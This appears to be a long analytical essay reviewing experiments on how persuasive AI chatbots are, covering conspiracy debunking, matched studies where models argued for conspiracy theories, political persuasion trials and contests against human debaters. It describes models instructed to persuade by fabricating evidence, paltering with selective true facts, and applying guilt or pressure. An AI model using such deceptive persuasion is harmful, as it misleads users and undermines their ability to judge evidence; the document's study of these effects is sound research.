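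The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo to identify the persuasion strategies in every conversation. It found extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations in 83% of them, and much less use of emotional or social tactics. This is weaker evidence than the fact-check, because the model was rating its own conversations and, as Costello and colleagues warn, they had not validated the ratings. The model had also produced the list of strategies, by describing how it would approach the task. The list includes building rapport and discussing the harms of conspiracy beliefs, but not lying, flattery or false urgency, so the ratings could not have revealed those tactics even if they were common.

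A better way to find the cause is to change the conversation and see whether the effect survives. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025) did this in *Just the facts*, testing eight versions of a GPT-4 conversation with 1,297 people. In one version the AI kept its answers short, and in another it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The researchers told some participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and asked others to debate it. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, participants in the follow-up had to try to convince the AI that their theory was true while it tried to convince them otherwise.

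The effect persisted across most of these changes, including when the AI presented evidence without openly trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. In that version the AI could still be friendly, appeal to people's feelings or press them to reconsider, but their beliefs did not measurably change.

The experiment shows how these conversations worked, but its null result does not show that manipulation without evidence is always weak. If the 1,297 participants were split equally among the eight versions, each version had about 160, which is too few to rule out a small effect. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to behave decently, and a model that frightened or shamed people might have persuaded them without evidence.

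*Just the facts* also reports that only reasoning-based tactics statistically accounted for belief change, and that participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational approach. Both findings fit the experimental result, but neither would be convincing alone, because the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics within each conversation and people like to think they changed their minds for good reasons.

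The title *Just the facts* slightly overstates the case. In the experiments on Trump and Kirk, a third group read a list of the known facts without discussing them. The list reduced belief by only about 1 point relative to the control group, while the conversation reduced it by about 7. The AI may have helped by addressing each person's own reasons, by adding information that was not on the list, or just by holding their attention. When little was known, as in the Trump case, it also relied more on asking questions and urging caution until the facts came in, which is a legitimate way to argue but doesn't add evidence.

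Evidence also persuades people only if they believe it, and few participants could have checked the AI's claims during an eight-minute chat. Invented evidence might have persuaded them in the same way. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories. *Just the facts* therefore shows that people responded to what they took to be evidence, but we need the fact-check to know that the evidence in the 2024 study was mostly real.

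### Were the changes genuine?

Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted. The 2024 study has no usable measure of behaviour that might settle this. The researchers tried to collect one by having GPT-4 Turbo write petitions against each participant's theory, but fewer than half of the petitions they checked clearly opposed the theory. For example, for someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model proposed a petition for more government transparency about aliens.

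Rabb and colleagues tested this explanation. After an irrelevant chat, one group read a message saying that an AI had evaluated their belief and concluded that it was a conspiracy theory, and that conspiracy theories are dangerous. The message made the purpose of the experiment obvious without giving any reasons. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, so the message accounts for only about 4 of the 13 points. Some of that 4-point drop may reflect sincere changes in belief, since people can reasonably take an AI's verdict into account.

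*Just the facts* provides evidence that people did not lower their ratings merely to oblige the researchers, even though a patient three-round argument may put more social pressure on them than a single message. In the version without counterevidence, the AI had the same persuasive goal and participants could presumably guess what it wanted, yet their ratings did not fall. The lasting effects also suggest that people were not just being obliging, but less strongly, because some people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it.

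Costello and colleagues also treat the durability of the change in belief as a sign of careful thought. They cite a psychological theory that people who weigh arguments change their minds for longer than people who respond to superficial cues. Durability is then some evidence that participants deliberated, but not that the AI was honest, since people can believe an uncorrected lie for years.

### Was it manipulation?

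If manipulation means bypassing a person's reason, the typical conversation in the 2024 study was not manipulation. The AI answered the reasons that participants had given, and they could reply and disagree. They also did not change their minds by more than the evidence justified. In the antisemitism study, the average rating fell from 82 to 67. For a person whose rating fell by that much, evidence of about 2.25 to 1 against the theory would justify the change. The historical evidence for the Holocaust, which some participants doubted, is far stronger than that, so if anything, people changed their minds too little.

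People who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. It is reasonable to give more weight to a trusted source if the trust is deserved, so this pattern alone doesn't show blind deference. Even people with minimal trust in AI reduced their belief by an estimated 7 to 14 points.

On the trickery account, persuasion is manipulative if the persuader is trying to lead people astray. The researchers wanted to correct beliefs they considered false, so on Noggle's view their aim was the opposite of manipulative. But some participants had named a real conspiracy, and the AI had the same instructions with them, which meant arguing against a true belief. The researchers presumably did not intend this, but it shows that the prompt was not honest in itself. The AI was arguing for an assigned conclusion, which happened to be true in most conversations.

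Like a defence lawyer, the AI in these experiments argues for a conclusion chosen in advance. We don't call that manipulation when the arguments are fair, but an advocate is tempted to palter, which means to mislead people with true statements. In 1979, a US House committee concluded that Kennedy was probably assassinated as a result of a conspiracy, relying largely on a sound recording that later experts rejected. An AI could list accurate evidence that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone and never mention the committee, and a fact-checker who assessed its claims one by one would miss the omission and rate them all true.

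*Just the facts* partly addresses this concern because it included a version in which the AI only provided information, and the effect did not depend on open advocacy. However, a selection of facts can still be one-sided. To rule out paltering, someone would have to check what the AI left out as well as what it said. The lack of such a check is the largest gap in the case for calling these conversations honest.

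The AI probably also used some emotional pressure. The researchers' examples of its debunking tactics include the line "Focusing on unfounded theories disrespects the victims and their families." That may be a good reason not to repeat a rumour, but it has no bearing on whether the rumour is true, and it comes close to a guilt trip. Such appeals to harm made up a larger share of the AI's sentences in the Kirk experiment than in conversations about older theories. Still, the null result without counterevidence suggests that these appeals did not cause the change in beliefs in the standard debunking conversations.

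As for hidden influence, participants in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI. They did not see its prompt, but its purpose must have been fairly obvious once it began to argue against their theory. The effect did not depend on people being unsure of that purpose, because telling them the aim in *Just the facts* did not undermine it. Other information about an AI can matter, though. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a model less persuasive after treatments that made it seem politically biased.

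Results are mixed on whether it matters that people know they are talking to an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and found no significant difference. Ballot and colleagues found a large difference. Belief fell by 13.8 points relative to the control group when they falsely presented the chatbot as a person, such as a journalist or a student, and by 7.9 points when they said it was an AI. They had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those people may have been harder to persuade, though they were similar to the remaining participants in age, education and initial belief.

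If Ballot and colleagues are right, deception about the speaker can nearly double an effect even when the AI follows the same instructions. That gives some support to the argument from size, but Costello and colleagues got a large effect without this deception.

Klenk's standard, that a persuader must care whether the method reveals good reasons, is harder to meet. The prompt made effective persuasion the main goal and didn't require accuracy, which sounds like indifference. But it also instructed the AI to use the person's own reasoning and give them room to reflect. The researchers hypothesized that good evidence would work, and they checked afterwards whether the evidence was accurate. This shows that they cared about reasons, though their prompt did little to ensure that the AI gave good ones.

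Most participants were probably better off with weaker beliefs in false theories, so the experiment also passes Barnhill's test, which is whether the influence is likely to be against the person's interests. One possible downside is that people came to trust AI more. In a small supplementary study of 101 people, trust in AI rose after the debunking conversation, although there was no control group. Greater trust helps people when an AI is accurate, but it also makes them more likely to believe an AI's errors.

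The typical conversation in the 2024 study was therefore rational persuasion on most accounts of manipulation, though omissions and Klenk's standard leave some doubt. It is a clear counterexample to the premise that an AI must be manipulating people if it changes their beliefs a great deal, and it comes from a field where many experts had expected honest argument to fail.

This counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that a large shift makes manipulation more likely. The researchers selected people with mostly false beliefs and told the AI to argue against those beliefs, so the facts supported the AI's position in nearly every conversation. The results give us a rough idea of how often honest argument produces a large shift under those favourable conditions, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. They cannot give us the numerator, which is how often a manipulative AI would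 produce a shift of the same size, because the AI argued only against conspiracy theories.

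## Matched experiments: the same AI arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

To learn how often a misleading AI produces a large belief shift, researchers have to let the AI argue for the false side as well. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. (The paper is the July 2026 version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with a new title and a fourth experiment.) Each participant talked with an AI that argued either against a conspiracy theory ("debunking") or for one ("bunking").

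The 2024 study had recruited believers, and it is hard to measure how well an AI promotes a theory to people who already accept it. Testing bunking on sceptics and debunking on believers would not work either, because the two groups differ psychologically in many ways, and those differences might explain any difference in the effects.

Costello and colleagues therefore asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and used a language model to check that the description sounded uncertain. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each of them to bunking or debunking so that the two groups were comparable. They instructed the AI in both groups to be as persuasive as possible, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to lie and invent evidence.

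There was no control group, because people who chatted about something else in earlier experiments had barely changed their beliefs. This makes the comparison slightly less reliable. If ratings would have drifted down by 1 point anyway, the measured effect of debunking is 1 point too large and that of bunking 1 point too small.

### Equal shifts, unequal honesty

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in size runs from a 1-point larger effect for arguing against to a 4-point larger effect for arguing in favour, so the two were about equally persuasive.

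The second experiment tested the standard GPT-4o on 814 people and had much the same result. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the model argued for the theory in 97% of the bunking conversations.

The researchers also had an AI with web search rate the accuracy of the model's factual claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated below 40 as false. The third experiment, in which the AI had to be truthful, is included here for comparison.

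| Experiment | Debunking: change in belief | Bunking: change in belief | Debunking: false claims | Bunking: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

In the second experiment, the AI made false claims five times as often when arguing for the conspiracy theory as when arguing against it, yet people's beliefs shifted by almost the same amount. Someone who knew only that a participant's belief had shifted by 12 points could not have guessed which side the AI had argued. When arguing against the theory, the standard model made far fewer false claims than the one without safeguards and was just as persuasive.

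Debunking also weakened belief in theories that nobody had mentioned, as in the 2024 study. But bunking strengthened belief in unmentioned theories, so this spillover isn't a sign that the AI argued honestly.

### What a very large shift indicates

In the first experiment, bunking and debunking shifted belief by similar amounts on average, but the shifts were distributed differently. Bunking moved many people slightly, while debunking more often led people to abandon the theory. After debunking, 16% of participants had moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% after bunking.

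With 100 people in each group, we should expect 16 very large shifts (40 points or more) from debunking and 7 from bunking, so 16 of the 23, or about 70%, come from debunking. The likelihood ratio for bunking is 7/16, or about 0.44. If we think a conversation is equally likely to be bunking or debunking, and then learn that it produced a very large shift, the probability of bunking falls from 50% to about 30%. If only one conversation in five is bunking, the probability falls from 20% to about 10%.

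This experiment found the opposite of what the argument from size predicts. A very large shift was evidence that the AI was not the misleading one. A shift of less than 40 points was very weak evidence that it was, raising the probability of bunking from 50% to just under 53%.

The calculation uses only the size of the shift in belief. Someone who also knew its direction could tell which side the AI had argued, but would still need to know whether the theory was true to tell who had been misled.

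The ratio of 0.44 is unlikely to hold everywhere. It comes from one model, and Costello and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data. The limits of the scale may also have contributed to the gap. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but rise by only 35. If this explained the whole gap, the true ratio would be close to 1, and we could not infer from a very large shift which AI had produced it.

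Bunking did produce some very large shifts. One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior" (chemtrails are chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray in secret). GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant began calling for people to stand up to those in power. Their rating went from 49 to 99. To justify that change, honest evidence would have to favor the theory by about 103 to 1. We know from the transcript and the fact-check, not from the two ratings, that this person was deceived.

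### Does the result depend on uncertain participants?

People who are unsure about a theory often know little about it, so they have little knowledge with which to counter a false argument. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered questions with known answers, mostly about physics and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. An AI then argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it, which could be right or wrong.

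When the AI disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong. These figures exclude conversations in which the AI's record of right or wrong advice could have distorted the comparison. Almost all of the gap came from people who had been confident. It was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

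On Jones and colleagues' scale, 0% confidence means having no idea, so 50% confidence corresponds to a rating of 25 or 75 on the conspiracy scale. Costello and colleagues used those same ratings as the limits for their participants, so they selected the people among whom truth has little or no advantage. Their finding of equal shifts may not apply to people with firm opinions.

Among confident people, though, a change of mind is slight evidence that the AI's argument was true. The AI is predicted to persuade 77% of people who are 90% confident in the wrong view and 60% of those who are equally confident in the right one, so the likelihood ratio for a false argument is 60 / 77, or about 0.78.

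Another experiment seems to show a much greater advantage for truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers towards either the right or the wrong one of two options. The quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers, chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

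But these figures include people who would have chosen the same answer without any help. Suppose quiz takers working alone get 71% of the questions right. An honest Claude then raises the share choosing its answer from 71% to about 89%, and a deceptive Claude raises it from 29% to about 46%. Each adds about 17 or 18 points, so the two could be equally persuasive despite the 43-point gap between the raw figures.

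### Bunking is not the same as manipulation

Costello and colleagues compared an AI arguing for conspiracy theories with an AI arguing against them. Their fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for them ("bunking") is a reasonable stand-in for deception, but not for other kinds of manipulation. Nobody told the AI to make people feel guilty or rush them into a decision, and such tactics might change beliefs differently.

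The AI had the same permission to lie when debunking, and in the first experiment nearly one in eight of its debunking claims was false. Debunking therefore wasn't purely rational persuasion either. The AI deceived anyone who gave up a false theory because of an invented statistic, even though they ended up closer to the truth.

The two groups therefore differ in how much deception they contained, and some debunking conversations were less honest than some bunking ones. This overlap probably makes the groups look more alike than purely honest and purely deceptive groups would. But it is unlikely to hide a strong link between lying and effect size, because debunking by the standard model was more honest and, if anything, slightly more effective.

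### Telling the AI to be truthful

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers no longer allowed the AI to lie and told the standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.6 points.

This truth constraint does little to limit a debunker, who has plenty of accurate evidence to use, and *Just the facts* found that debunking depended on evidence. It limits someone promoting a false theory more, because they have few accurate arguments to use.

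When an AI promotes a false theory, a large shift in belief does make it more likely that the AI lied, since it moved people much further when it was free to lie. But an observer can use this evidence only if they already know the theory is false. If they don't, a large shift from an AI constrained to tell the truth is more likely to mean that it was debunking a theory.

Part of the drop came from conversations in which the truth-constrained model failed to argue for the theory. According to the paper's earlier version, which covered the first three experiments, this happened in about 15% of the bunking conversations. The model often began by promoting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the model failed, which pulled down the average.

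The earlier version gives that average as a rise of 4.8 points, so belief must have risen by about 8 points in the remaining conversations. That is about a third less than the 11.9 points in the second experiment. (The earlier version puts the reduction in these conversations at 67%, which is hard to reconcile with its own averages.) So roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 points seems to come from the AI abandoning its assignment, and half from having to argue without lies.

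### True claims and a false picture

The truth-constrained AI still persuaded some people of false theories, although only about 6% of its checkable claims were rated false. Those claims might matter. The AI made about twelve checkable claims per conversation, so roughly two were rated false in every three conversations.

But bunking also raised belief when the AI was most accurate. The earlier version ranked each experiment's bunking conversations by the average accuracy of the AI's claims. In the top quarter, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because an AI can argue more accurately for a theory that has some truth in it, and a conversation with a high average can still include one decisive lie. Still, it is hard to explain rises this large by false claims alone.

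Costello and colleagues think the AI was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A speaker can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models slant factual material towards a goal, also draws on research into subtler methods. The order of arguments and the precision of numbers can change how people interpret the same facts.

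An AI could use true statements to mislead someone about chemtrails. It could point out that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and that the US Navy secretly sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 to study how a germ attack might spread. If it leaves out that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice, formed from water vapour, the listener may come away with a false picture.

We can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence about a theory. Two favour it and eight count against it, each by 3 to 1. Someone who starts at 50% and hears only the two favourable pieces should multiply their odds by 3 × 3 = 9, which takes them to 90%. If they hear all ten, they should end up with odds of 1 to 729, or about 0.1%.

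The listener who went to 90% responded correctly to true statements, so checking each claim or comparing the shift with the evidence presented would not reveal that the speaker had left out unfavourable facts. A listener who suspected this could partly allow for it, but could not know how many facts were missing.

Paltering is also hard to recognise in a transcript. When two researchers coded a sample of conversations for a range of tactics in the study by Jones and colleagues, they agreed least about misleading statements. An AI model then coded the full set and found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%. If that is roughly right, persuaders who are free to lie seldom limit themselves to paltering. A truth constraint may make paltering more common because it rules out lying, the easier option.

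### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, which are newer models, with their standard safeguards. The prompts again allowed lying. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, but across the models, arguing for the truth still had no consistent advantage.

Refusals make it harder to infer manipulation from a persuasion score. A model that readily debunks conspiracy theories but refuses to argue for them may score high for persuasiveness on a test that combines all its conversations, and nearly all of that score will come from debunking. A model that agrees to do both could get the same score by misleading half of its users.

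The researchers also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while bunking had little effect. Perhaps people whose belief in a theory has risen from 55 to 68 are still not ready to endorse it in public, whereas people who have turned against a theory are happy to say so.

The size of the effect depends on which outcome is measured. A researcher who looked only at the posts would have concluded that bunking barely works, even though the AI had promoted the theories and people had come to believe them more. If effect size were a test of manipulation, the same conversations would count as manipulative or not depending on the measure chosen.

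### Corrections, ratings and trust

After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below where it started.

The honest correction therefore changed people's ratings more than the deception had. The chemtrails participant's rating rose 50 points during the deceptive conversation, then fell 89 points, from 99 to 10, after the correction.

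The correction worked partly through its rebuttal, but also because people learned that an AI had misled them and could easily tell what answer the researchers now hoped for. They gave their final rating straight away, so the experiment does not show how they would have responded to a correction weeks later, or how long its effect would last.

A belief's collapse under correction doesn't show that manipulation produced it. Only the bunking group received corrections, and people who had been debunked might also have changed their minds again if a second AI had told them the first was unreliable.

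Participants' own opinions of the AI were a worse guide than the size of the shift. In the first experiment they gave the bunking AI better ratings on several measures:

| Measure | Scale | Debunking | Bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of arguments | 1 to 5 | 3.84 | 4.11 |
| New information | 1 to 10 | 5.14 | 6.15 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial | −2 to 2 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Increase in trust in AI | 1 to 7 | 0.37 | 0.52 |

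Participants rated the two AIs as about equally biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the bunking AI seemed more collaborative because it agreed with participants, who had chosen theories they found partly credible, while the debunking AI challenged them. Invented evidence is also likely to be new to the listener. A company choosing between the two AIs by user satisfaction would have picked the one that misled people.

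Conversational style can raise trust too. In an experiment by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

People also do not reliably learn from experience which AI to trust. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave participants four conversations with an AI that was always right or always wrong, then had the same AI argue against an answer the participant had confidently got right. Participants who had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation gave in to the previously reliable AI 67% of the time and to the unreliable one 21% of the time. Those who had not seen the answers gave in to the reliable AI 38% of the time and to the unreliable one 48% of the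 time, a difference that could be due to chance.

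## Experiments on what makes political arguments by AI persuasive

The conspiracy experiments mainly varied which side the AI argued for. To find out what makes an AI persuasive, researchers have to vary the AI itself. The largest experiments of this kind are about politics.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the AI Security Institute's political experiments. In them, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The experiments used the standard design, with conversations averaging nine minutes and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

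### What the researchers changed

A typical conversation had an effect of about 9 points. The researchers then measured how much each change to the AI added:

| Change to the AI | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
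| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the AI personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive on average, but later training could matter more than size. OpenAI trained two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differently after the initial stage, and their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points. The researchers would expect a smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

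The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how far a given reply would move someone. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. It closely resembles the imaginary chatbot that keeps whichever messages move people furthest, and that chatbot seems to count as manipulative on Klenk's view whatever it says. In commercial models the method added only 0.6 points to an effect of nearly 10, so nobody could have told from the size of the effect that the method was in use.

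The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. An AI told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for one told to focus on facts and evidence. Two techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and swaps personal stories. These techniques might still work well for human persuaders, who may come across as more sincere.

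Personal information made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party, but no method added more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum fear that online manipulation exploits individual weaknesses. If these AIs worked mainly that way, personal information should have helped more. However, age and party are a poor guide to what someone is ashamed or afraid of.

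Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a persuasive 200-word message from an AI without talking to it. The message had an effect of 6 or 7 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. Most of the effect therefore did not require an AI that could adjust its pressure to a person's reactions.

### The role of facts

The researchers counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could check, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce larger effects, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise, and it was most persuasive when told to use them. Across all versions of the AI, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

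This link could be misleading, because telling an AI to use facts may also change its tone or the length of its messages. A more direct test is to tell the AI not to use facts. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran this test before national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates, then rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the AIs could argue freely, while others were told not to use facts.

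| Election | Gap between the two sides, facts allowed | Gap, no facts |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The gap is the difference between people who heard from one candidate's AI and people who heard from the other's, not between either group and a control group. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points when it could use facts.

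The AI lost more than half of its effect when it had to argue without facts. Its instructions also banned counterevidence, critical thinking and every other "reason-based" strategy, so the experiment shows that reasons in general matter but doesn't isolate the effect of facts. The AI could still use metaphors, warmth and appeals to civic duty. In Canada these were enough to produce a 4-point gap, whereas in *Just the facts* an AI without counterevidence had no measurable effect on conspiracy beliefs. Still, the AI that could reason with people produced larger shifts, so a large shift in these conversations was a sign that the AI had given reasons.

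The size of the effect also depended heavily on the topic. In the 2024 US presidential election, the gap between people who talked with a pro-Trump AI and people who talked with a pro-Harris AI was only 2.9 points. Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Among people without strong views on the proposal, the gap between those who heard the case for it and those who heard the case against it was 22.7 points. The AI's claims about psychedelics were mostly accurate, with a median score of 90 out of 100. The gap was probably larger for psychedelics because most Americans had already heard a lot about Donald Trump but very little about licensing psychedelics.

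### More persuasive but less accurate

An AI that persuades people by making claims may make false ones. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with professionals' ratings, rated 81% of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments as accurate. But several of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

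The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average version. The AI would make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16%. The listener would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1.

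This is some of the best evidence for the argument from size. If we know only that one of these AIs was unusually persuasive, we should expect it to have made more false claims than the others. But the pattern depends on why the AI was persuasive. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness unchanged.

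Even where persuasion and inaccuracy rise together, the false claims may not be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* studies, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." The inaccuracy may instead arise because an AI that tries to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of facts it knows well and starts guessing.

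The fabrication test was weak, though, because the model already made some false claims and the instruction raised their share by only 2.5 percentage points. Lies probably also matter less when both sides have plenty of true claims to use, as they do on most political issues. An AI promoting conspiracy theories had fewer, and restricting it to true claims did make it less persuasive.

The US election experiment offers a starker comparison. The pro-Trump AI scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris AI, though both had instructions to be fact-based. After talking with the pro-Harris AI, the share of people intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and after talking with the pro-Trump AI, the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4. The margins of error overlap, so a large difference in accuracy came with no clear difference in effect. (Both figures are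 high for politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.)

Whether these errors amount to manipulation depends on the account. Nobody told the election AIs to mislead people, which matters on Noggle's view. The psychologist Tom Stafford says the errors resemble bullshit in the philosophical sense, which is talk meant to sound right without regard for its truth (Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*). That is close to the indifference that Klenk considers the mark of manipulation.

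### Outperforming human experts

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that added them, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded exchanged typed messages with either a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which.

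| Persuader | Effect on attitudes, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the coaching, which consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who argued about politics in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

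The experiments did not include experienced salespeople, or a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts, so they do not show that AI is now more persuasive than any human. Even if it were, that ranking would only measure how far persuaders move people's ratings, and it would be the same whether the winner had better evidence or told more convincing lies. The elite debaters moved people nearly twice as far as ordinary participants did, and hardly anyone would conclude that the debaters were twice as manipulative. Some AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones.

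The AI may have been more persuasive than champion debaters because it wrote more and faster, rather than because it used something other than argument. It replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

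The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, but it did not fully explain it. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation for the human debaters, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The coached debaters still tied with the slower AI in persuasiveness, so they seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

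In the last experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave 21 pence more on average after talking with the AI and 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The researchers had told the AI to use facts about what donations achieve, but listeners rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in a questionnaire, including making them think they would regret not giving and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. People who feel convinced may give high ratings for everything. But if the ratings are accurate, the AI applied some pressure along with the facts, and we can't tell from the 21 pence increase how much each contributed.

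### Is persuasion by information legitimate?

If AI persuades people mainly by giving them information, its influence may seem legitimate. Stafford defends a view like this. He argues that language models have no magic words that unlock people's minds, and that they persuade as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. People can inspect a stated reason and reject it, which they can't do with a hidden influence. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

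Some of the results suggest that people responded to what the AI told them. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7. The AI's advantage over humans was also larger among people who knew little about the issue, as we would expect if it persuaded people by telling them things they didn't know.

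However, "information" in these experiments means checkable claims, and an invented statistic counts as much as a real one. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing errors, as the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. As in the conspiracy experiments, people may have responded sensibly to evidence that only looked strong.

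Listeners also had little time to check the claims. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener who was given 37 claims had about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and write a reply. Checking one claim properly could take several minutes. A listener probably can't examine 37 claims at this speed, even if each one is true and clearly stated.

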